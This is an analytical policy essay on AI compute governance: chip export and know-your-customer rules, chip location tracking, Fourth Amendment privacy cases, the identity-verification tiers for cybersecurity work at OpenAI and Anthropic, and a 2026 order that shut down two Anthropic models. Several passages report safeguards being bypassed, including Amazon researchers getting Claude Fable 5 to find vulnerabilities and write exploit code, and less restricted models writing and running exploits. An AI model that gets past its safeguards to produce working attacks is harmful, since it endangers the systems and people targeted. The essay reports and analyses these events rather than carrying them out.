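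A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of compute to a company based in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

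Suppliers therefore have to find out who a data centre's customers are, and whether those customers are training or providing models for somebody else. If the data centre will not say, the supplier is presumed under the rule to have known of a prohibited use. This amounts to a know-your-customer rule that runs from the chip maker to the data centre to the customer. The information collected is about companies, and nobody has much reason to ask about a person who rents a few chips.

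The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The department had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, and it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed extra power. After 2001, the government similarly stretched an existing law to cover phone records. This time it acted in public, and companies have 60 days to comment, though the rule is already in force.

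### How many customers a threshold catches

Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reports by developers themselves. Suppose a cloud customer rents 10,000 chips, each of which delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice. Reaching the threshold takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

That is about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost the customer about $139 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. No student, hobbyist or ordinary business comes near this, so supporters are right that such a threshold would affect few people today.

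The November rule is much stricter on Chinese companies. A customer with 760 of these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

A fixed threshold also covers more people as chips improve. With chips ten times as fast, the same run would take 29 days. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of reaching the threshold would fall from $139 million to about $17 million in six years and $4 million in ten. Inflation took more than half a century to reduce the real value of the banks' $10,000 threshold by the same proportion as that six-year fall.

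Egan and Heim expected this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a government that wants to keep catching dangerous models may have to lower the threshold just as cheaper chips bring more customers above it. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the customer in this example would reach in 29 days.

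Even a low threshold would miss some dangers. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some specialised models need little compute but still raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They advised against trying to catch all such models through cloud records, because doing so would burden the industry and produce more information than officials could use.

### From training models to running them

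Egan and Heim's proposal covers training, but they suggested that oversight might later extend to running models. That would change who comes under scrutiny.

Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2×10¹¹ operations per token. A heavy user with a million tokens a day uses about 7.3×10¹⁹ operations a year. One such user would take 1.4 million years to reach 10²⁶ operations, while a chatbot company with 1.4 million of them would reach it every year.

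If the threshold covered running models, the cloud company would report the chatbot company, which the government already knows about. To find out whether someone was using the chatbot to plan an attack, officials would need information about its users and what they typed.

The government could instead lower the threshold to catch a person who runs an open-weight model on rented chips. Eight of the chips in the example perform about 2.8×10²⁰ operations a day. A threshold at that level would be about 360,000 times lower than 10²⁶ and would apply to any university lab or small software company that rented one server for a day.

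The November rule already counts chip capacity the same way whether the customer uses the chips to train models or to run them. This matters little while the rule applies only to large Chinese customers. A domestic rule that used the same method would need a much higher limit to avoid covering ordinary businesses.

### Tracking exported chips

Customer checks do not help if smugglers have already moved the chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that shows whether they have ended up in a forbidden country. The March 2026 text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement.

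The department could choose between several methods, including inspections, certificates from the companies that run the chips, and "ping" checks, in which a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. A chip in Beijing could not pass for one in Singapore, some 4,500 kilometres away, unless the smuggler had extracted the secret key that identifies the chip.

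Inspections are easier to evade. The bill calls only for "periodic" ones, and Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that owners who expect an inspection can move incriminating equipment beforehand.

A ping reveals which chip responded, when, and roughly where it was, but nothing about its calculations. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says the method protects privacy without enabling government surveillance. That is a fair description of the current bill, because tracking a server in a rack does not reveal whether its owner visits a clinic or attends a political meeting, and the requirement covers only chips that go abroad.

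The chip industry opposed it anyway. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this account.

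On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tool for verifying the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Use at this scale is strong evidence that tracking is feasible.

Chip makers have a better argument against controls that can switch a chip off. Nvidia said in 2025 that a built-in kill switch or backdoor would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. The bill would create neither, since it would only locate chips. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced chip would have to verify its licence before going online. Anyone who controlled the licences,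 or stole the means of issuing them, could then shut down data centres. Congress should weigh that risk separately from a location check, which is only modestly intrusive.

The scale of chip smuggling is unclear. Nvidia has called the known diversion of chips "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has, but it has an obvious interest in a low estimate. An American criminal investigation into alleged smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia's, has increased support for the bill in Congress.

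A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, its backers secured the last senator's consent they needed to attach it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The other two measures do not include the Remote Access Security Act. Congress has not yet passed the defence bill.

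### What a worldwide pause would need to log

Some people who fear advanced AI want a worldwide pause on training more capable models. The measures above would not be enough to enforce one, because export rules do not cover American companies at home and a cloud company's customer checks do not cover a developer that owns its chips.

Inspectors would first need a register tracking each advanced chip from the factory through every sale. They would also need a log for each large cluster showing who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. The log would have to identify people as well as accounts, because one developer could spread a training run across several shell companies. It would have to go back years, because a developer can save a half-trained model and finish it elsewhere. Inspectors would also need some way to check what kind of work the chips were doing, because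 a developer could pass off training as ordinary customer traffic.

The scale of monitoring depends on the computing limit. If a pause banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, 100 of the chips in the earlier example could break it in 289 days. Inspectors would have to watch clusters of that size, which a university or a medium-sized company might own. Better algorithms would push the limit lower, so inspectors would have to watch even smaller clusters.

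Supporters could reasonably answer that a pause nobody can verify would penalise only the countries that kept their word. But governments could also learn from the logs who was doing what kind of research, and use that against a foreign competitor or a domestic critic. Restricting the logs to one purpose would be much harder than restricting pings from exported chips, because the logs would contain people's names and last for years.

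### Billing records and encrypted files in court

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, would probably protect the content of cloud customers' computing much better than their billing records. Lu expects the third-party doctrine to leave hours of use, payments and login addresses unprotected, since cloud companies record them in the ordinary course of business. Courts have treated dialled phone numbers and IP addresses the same way.

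Training data and other stored files are different. Lu compares encrypting them to locking a briefcase, which shows that the owner expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption is more like writing in code, which the Fourth Amendment did not historically protect. When Lu wrote, courts had not settled whether encrypting cloud data gives it Fourth Amendment protection.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches only by the government and those acting for it. Several appeals courts have held that technology companies are not government agents when they choose to scan for images of child abuse, even though the law makes them report what they find. The 2024 proposal required cloud companies to report only what they already knew. A rule that made them search customers' training data would look much more like a government search.

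If a cloud company cannot read the data, such a rule would also force it to write software that can. Lu argues that this would violate the First Amendment, because courts have treated computer code as speech and the government may not normally compel people to speak. A similar dispute arose in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help it break into a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got in another way before the courts resolved the dispute.

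This is the weaker part of Lu's case. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and software that unlocks files looks more like the second kind. A narrower argument is stronger. The government can usually make a company disclose plain facts, such as how many chips a customer rented, but a rule that makes the company judge whether a model is potentially malicious compels it to give an opinion.

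The Supreme Court has since strengthened the protection for personal data held by technology companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it had ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain a week or more of records showing which phone masts a person's phone connected to. These records reveal a person's location at nearly all times, and people can hardly avoid creating them. The court left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

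The US Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's location data on every phone within 150 metres. Google first provided anonymous data on 19 devices. The police wanted more detail on all 19, and accepted it for only nine because Google insisted. Google finally gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

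The court ruled 6–3 that this was a search, even though it covered only two hours of Chatrie's movements. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when a company stores them. The court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and it left in place the older rulings on bank records and dialled numbers.

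Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result through property law. Google's terms called the location history the user's information and let the user edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch considered it the user's property.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the bank-records ruling settled the case because Chatrie had chosen to turn on an optional service and had let Google use the data for its own business. Alito also pointed out that Google had stopped storing location histories on its servers in 2025, so the court was making sweeping law about an obsolete technique. He thought the court had abandoned the limits it placed on its own ruling in *Carpenter*.

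*Chatrie* considerably strengthens Lu's argument about content. A customer's files in the cloud are hard to distinguish from the emails and documents that Kagan described. Gorsuch's test supports the same conclusion, because the main cloud companies' terms leave customers in control of their data. A bill for chip-hours fails both tests because the cloud company creates it for its own use and it reveals little about anyone's private life. A company that signs a contract for 10,000 chips also chooses far more deliberately than someone who carries a phone.

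Detailed usage logs are the hard case. Logs showing that a company's chips were busy all night reveal nothing intimate, and as Alito noted in his dissent, the government can inspect some closely regulated industries without a warrant. But a record of each time a named person used an AI model over several years could reveal that person's working hours, illnesses and worries, even without the text of the questions. The reasoning in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* would support protecting such a record, but no Supreme Court ruling yet does so. Foreigners abroad, whom the current rules mainly target, generally cannot invoke the Fourth Amendment.

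## Identity checks for users of frontier models

A cloud company's records can show which firm rented ten thousand chips, but not who is asking the model trained on them how to break into a bank's network. OpenAI and Anthropic now check the identity of some of their users. They do this under their own terms of service, without a legislative vote, and both have changed their rules several times since 2025.

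### OpenAI's tiers

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a Verified Organization status for developers building on its models. To use the most advanced models, a developer had to submit government ID from a country OpenAI supported. Each ID could verify only one organisation, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). A developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, that biometric data would be auctioned as soon as some vendor went bankrupt. The rule applied regardless of how a model was used, so someone who wanted the best one for a recipe app needed ID, as did someone doing security research.

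In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives users who verify their identity fewer refusals on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from someone repairing the code or from someone planning to attack it, and that restrictions had hindered honest work. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that users could verify themselves with a photo of an ID, processed by the company Persona, but still had to apply separately for the best tools.

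In August OpenAI added two more tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue users get fewer refusals on some models, but only Red users get fewer on the flagship, Astra. Since October OpenAI has also required individuals to have a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a sign-in. This is sensible because verified accounts are attractive to thieves.

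### What a verified user gets

Companies defend these checks mainly by arguing that if they cannot tell defenders from attackers, they have to apply the same restrictions to everybody. Lenient restrictions would help criminals, and strict ones would stop a hospital's security staff from testing their own systems.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the models' responses varied with the user's level of access. A user asked GPT-5.5 to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, which many websites use. The ordinary version refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to detect vulnerable versions of React. The version for verified users wrote the exploit and a test server to try it on. That version refused to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, ran it.

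OpenAI chose these examples and did not publish refusal rates for ordinary security work. But it said GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable. So for this kind of work, a user's identity largely determines what a model will do for them.

Identity checks may deter users from misusing a model, but they also do nothing to stop a model from exceeding an honest user's instructions. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI's warning that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "whether from misuse or misalignment". The risk of misalignment is one reason the companies also monitor what verified users do.

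### Passports and selfies on Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) called Claude the first major chatbot to do so. This is true only in a narrow sense, because OpenAI already checked developers' identities and Persona already supplied biometric age checks for ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*.

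Anthropic told reporters in April that the identity checks applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse. In June a spokesperson described them as a way for people with flagged accounts to appeal instead of losing access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* sets broader rules and says users may also be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or during "routine platform integrity checks".

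Anthropic's new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July, lets it collect an image of a user's ID, the number and date of birth on it, a photo or video of the user, and a template of their facial geometry. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits these changes to consumer plans, so they do not cover people whose employers buy Claude for them. Consumers can refuse a check, but Techzine found it unclear what would happen if they did.

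Techzine also suspected that Anthropic wanted the checks because of the June order barring foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic denied that the checks were connected to those models, and the first checks came two months before the order.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

The most elaborate of these systems is for security professionals. Claude may block attempts to prove that a flaw is exploitable or to run a penetration test, in which a tester breaks into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes those blocks for approved customers on paid plans. On 6 October 2026, the company expanded the program from one level of access to three.

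| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

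An individual applying for Defense Access shows a physical photo ID, may have to take a selfie, and describes the work. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must attest that it protects its accounts with more than a password and replaces its API keys (the codes its software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days.

Red Team Access requires evidence that Anthropic can check against other sources. A testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference. A company's in-house team must prove that the company runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves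 every test in advance. All Red Team applicants also attest to background checks, so the scrutiny covers more people than the one who fills in the form.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operations and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It does not name the agencies or explain whether they can veto an applicant. Officials may know, for instance, that a supposed contractor is a front for a foreign intelligence service. But no statute sets the criteria, and a European electricity company that applied would presumably have a foreign government examine its application.

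Participants in the programme must normally let Anthropic retain data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, but has not made this generally available. These exceptions will probably help large companies more than independent researchers. OpenAI also has not exempted verified users from retention by default.

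### What stays open without a check

Most people don't need to apply for additional access, because they can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects keep that access and can try again after seven days. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, people who fail a check also keep the access they already had.

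Accounts differ on how much security workers gain from that access. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's standard filters block most cybersecurity prompts, while OpenAI called the ordinary GPT-5.5 exceptional for common tasks such as secure code review. OpenAI's description probably fits the experience of a programmer looking for bugs, and SiliconANGLE's that of a researcher who needs a working exploit.

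Verification does not give users access to every blocked subject. Anthropic's programme keeps biology safeguards in place at every tier, so a virologist who joins is still subject to them.

### Where the documents go

Anthropic decides how identity documents may be used and how long to keep them, while Persona collects and stores them. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy them or train models on them.

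Anthropic's help page does not give a retention period. The April version, reproduced in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, said that Persona had to delete the data within limits Anthropic had set. The current version omits that sentence, and users cannot tell whether the contract has changed. For South Korean users, a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, gives a retention period of three years for the data Persona holds to detect fraud and abuse.

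The help page also allows disclosure in fewer cases than the privacy policy does. According to the help page, identity data stays with the user, Anthropic and its fraud-prevention partners unless a valid legal process compels disclosure. Under the new privacy policy, according to ConductAtlas's comparison with the old one, Anthropic may share personal data with the authorities if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or deal with illegal activity. The old policy already allowed disclosure to assist investigations, so the change is smaller than it looks. Anthropic should still state whether the help page or the privacy policy governs passport scans.

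Much of the public criticism has been about Persona's investors. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund has invested in both Persona and Anthropic, and Thiel co-founded Palantir, which supplies surveillance technology to American immigration authorities. Persona says it does not work with federal agencies. The Next Web reported that about 2,500 Persona files had been accessible on a government-authorised server, but Biometric Update identified the exposed material as frontend code, which runs in a visitor's browser. Neither publication reported that anyone's passport had leaked.

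The stored documents are a stronger reason for concern than the investors, because they would attract thieves whoever owned the company, as the thefts from Discord's contractor and IDScan showed. Users in Illinois have some protection under the state's biometric privacy law, which lets people sue for $1,000 to $5,000 per violation when a company collects face templates without proper consent. Facebook settled one such case for $650 million.

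### Failed checks and missing papers

Both companies require a physical document. They reject photocopies, digital driving licences and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement licence may have nothing acceptable to show. OpenAI accepts residence permits and work-authorisation cards from countries on its list, which helps some immigrants. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI rejects anyone whose ID shows they are under 18.

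The consequences of failing an identity check depend on the reason for it. A security researcher without ID keeps the ordinary model but doesn't get extra help. Someone whose Claude account Anthropic has flagged may lose the account. Users who pass can still be banned, because the April help page listed being under 18 or signing up from an unsupported country among the reasons for a ban after verification, and an ID can reveal a user's age.

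Anthropic gives users several attempts at verification, a help form and an appeal against a ban. OpenAI is stricter, as its staff cannot override or explain a result, and it allows a retry or appeal only in some cases. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a forum user complained that Persona had accepted their documents in August 2025 but OpenAI still refused access. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the complaint, but the company has since admitted a similar problem, in which a technical error in its verification process led it to remove some Daybreak Blue users' access. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

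### The Cato Institute's eight premises

In November 2026 the Cato Institute argued that governments should not impose broad KYC duties on AI companies. It broke the case for such duties into eight premises:

1. Companies and customers are normally free to decide what records to keep.
2. Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime.
3. Other ways of dealing with that risk are unavailable or inadequate.
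4. Knowing more about customers would reduce the risk.
5. Companies can tell precisely when someone makes a risky transaction.
6. They will not collect unnecessary information, or at least will not misuse it.
7. Detection will lead to enforcement.
8. Enforcement will serve the common interest.

Cato accepts the first as the starting point and disputes the rest. It doubts that anyone can separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work, and gives the example of a tester working for a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang who type the same prompt. The example is good, but it is at least as much an argument for verification as against it. If the prompts are identical, a company can only block both people, help both, or find out more about them. OpenAI used the same ambiguity to justify its programme.

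Cato makes a stronger point next, which is that honest customers will describe their work truthfully and criminals will lie, so the checks would sort customers by how candid they are. This is a weakness of Defense Access for individuals, since a criminal with a genuine passport can write a plausible description of defensive work. The check deters people who are afraid of being traced but does little to stop anyone else. Red Team Access is harder to cheat because Anthropic wants evidence from public registries and certification bodies, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

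Cato suggests tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practice as alternatives, and wants the government to test these first. Cato is right that nobody has run such a test. However, it also argues that American subpoenas have little effect on criminals abroad, and if so, longer American sentences will not deter them much either. Better security practice is more promising, but many verified users are working on exactly that, so it complements identity checks more than it replaces them.

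Cato cites the record of the Bank Secrecy Act to argue that knowing more about customers achieves little. That record is good evidence against making AI companies report every customer who does cybersecurity work. It is less relevant to a one-time check for access, which need not involve a report to the government. The companies have not yet provided good evidence that such checks work. In their announcements, they explain who gets access but give no count of attacks prevented.

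Cato's best objection is that stored records could be stolen. A security team's prompts can reveal unpatched holes in its clients' systems, and the prompts of thousands of such teams, stored together, would give a thief a list of targets. Anthropic's programme requires retention of these customers' prompts unless they have an exemption. Letting customers control the storage would considerably reduce the risk, so Anthropic has good reason to offer that option to small customers too.

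Cato also predicts that many researchers and journalists will stop asking models about exploits if they know that someone is cataloguing their questions for possible government review. Recording people's questions under their names could well deter more people than the 2013 disclosures did, but nobody has measured whether it does.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that some users will switch to companies without identity checks or run models on their own machines. After American states introduced age checks, many viewers got around them. Users give up more by switching AI models if the alternatives are less capable, so identity checks will probably work best while the companies that use them stay ahead of open-weight models.

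A company can close a hacker's account without a subpoena. This makes attacks harder even though, as Cato rightly argues, American police will seldom catch a hacker in a country that ignores them. Cato's worry about small firms is better founded, because a new testing company with no recognised credential has to wait a year before it can apply for Red Team Access, while an established competitor can apply at once.

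Cato does accept identity checks where a company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. Anthropic's two higher tiers are fairly close to that arrangement, since they cover dangerous work and limit the number of users. OpenAI's 2025 rule is much further from it, because the rule covered developers regardless of what they were building.

### Whether the law requires checks

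Cato was arguing against rules that might come. As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires AI companies to identify their ordinary users. Anthropic says its checks help it comply with legal obligations, but it doesn't name any. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) mentions state and international regulations in the same general terms.

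The closest proposals in Congress would require age checks. HR 8250, a House bill from spring 2026, would require operating system providers to verify users' ages, according to Biometric Update. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to check the age of every user. Such laws would affect far more people than the cybersecurity programmes do.

The present checks are company policy, so they have no expiry date, and no law requires the companies to publish annual counts like those that showed how police used delayed-notice warrants. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access to its programme at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. But a company can also drop a check quickly if customers object. Discord abandoned its plan to use Persona for age checks within weeks.

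China requires identity checks by law. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video. A provider must verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile number, an identity-card number or the state's online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish through its own service. In 2023 regulators proposed a separate real-name clause for generative AI and then left it out of the final rules, but the deep-synthesis rules remained in force.

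Chinese phone numbers are already registered under real names, so a user may only have to type a code from a text message. This is much less trouble than photographing a passport and taking a selfie, and probably easier to forget. But the check also applies to people with no interest in hacking, and the authorities can trace an account through the phone company. OpenAI and Anthropic require more from each person but check far fewer people, and most of those who decline can still use an ordinary model.

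## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two AI models

OpenAI and Anthropic check the identity of only some users, so they do not know the nationality of most people who use their models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days later.

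The US government had used export controls on AI chips before, but never to control access to an AI model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

### From release to recall

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

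Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary. According to Lau and colleagues, senior officials asked Dario Amodei to withdraw both models voluntarily, and he refused.

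The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on a Friday. According to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted, Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to any destination abroad or to any foreign person "wherever located". This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had given no details of the danger.

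Anthropic shut both models down within hours. Those who lost access included Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing them at the time, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, including their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed unavailable until he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

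### Why a rule about foreigners requires everyone's papers

The deemed-export rule extends export law to some things that never leave the country. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague from India, the law treats the design as exported to India. The rule applies when the recipient is a foreign person, which broadly means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

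A laboratory can apply the rule because it already has its employees' papers. A chatbot company may have only a user's email address and payment card. An internet address gives a rough location but not a citizenship, and a driving licence doesn't prove citizenship either, because foreign students and workers can hold one. As with the 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers, the company would have to ask everyone, in this case for a passport or proof of residence. Anthropic's existing identity checks, which it says were unrelated to the two models, cover far too few people to enforce the rule.

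Businesses that build on the models would have the same problem. National Law Review warned that the rule could apply to foreign employees or contractors who use a model indirectly, through a sales platform or coding tool that sends requests to it. Steptoe, a law firm, suggested that global firms might have to base lawyers' access to tools on citizenship instead of role.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American hacker would have kept access while the British government's testers lost it. But officials had wanted the models repaired or withdrawn, and export law gave them no direct way to order that for American users. A ban on foreigners had that effect because Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models for everyone.

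### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. The department has sent such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says they normally concern specific customers and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

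Lutnick cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation meant to keep exports from reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither is an obvious basis for restricting a Canadian programmer's access to the models. The Commerce Department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

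The deemed-export rule applies only when somebody releases technology or source code to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic released neither, because a person who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or its code. The department itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

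The government's best reply is distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, distillation should not make every chatbot reply one. The analogy is good, though a court might read the rule more broadly for a frontier model than for ordinary software.

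Rozenshtein found the government's position at least plausible and offered a different legal argument. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include a model's instructions for building a cyberattack tool. Under that theory, some of a model's answers are exports, but harmless ones, such as a recipe or a letter to a landlord, are not. A ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers.

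### A cyber weapon or routine debugging

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

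Anthropic replied that the Amazon researchers had found a narrow technique that exposed minor, previously known flaws. It later reported that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific, and the government could have refuted it by naming a model that failed. If the claim is right, the order kept very little from attackers, since the other models stayed available and the department had no power to switch off the Chinese one.

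The government had better reason to worry about what might come next. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. It also expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of these abilities. The industry had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was. An official who learned that the safeguards had failed once could reasonably have wanted the model offline while experts investigated.

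That justifies a pause of a few days with a clear test for ending it. Lutnick's order had no end date, and the test seems to have changed during the negotiations. White House officials first said Anthropic must guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. They settled for a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

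### The lawsuit and the letter from Congress

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

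Legion dropped the suit in early July, days after the government withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. American courts rarely rule on an order that is no longer in force. They make exceptions when the government could easily repeat the action, and Lutnick had reserved the right to do so, which would have helped Legion argue for an exception. But a small company has little reason to keep paying lawyers over a point of principle once it has its software back.

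The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether using a chatbot is an export. For Anthropic's users, negotiation was probably faster than litigation would have been. Anthropic waited from March until late August for the California ruling against the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Judges can issue a preliminary order much sooner, and Legion had planned to ask for one. Even so, the department could impose a shutdown, obtain concessions and lift it before any court examined its authority.

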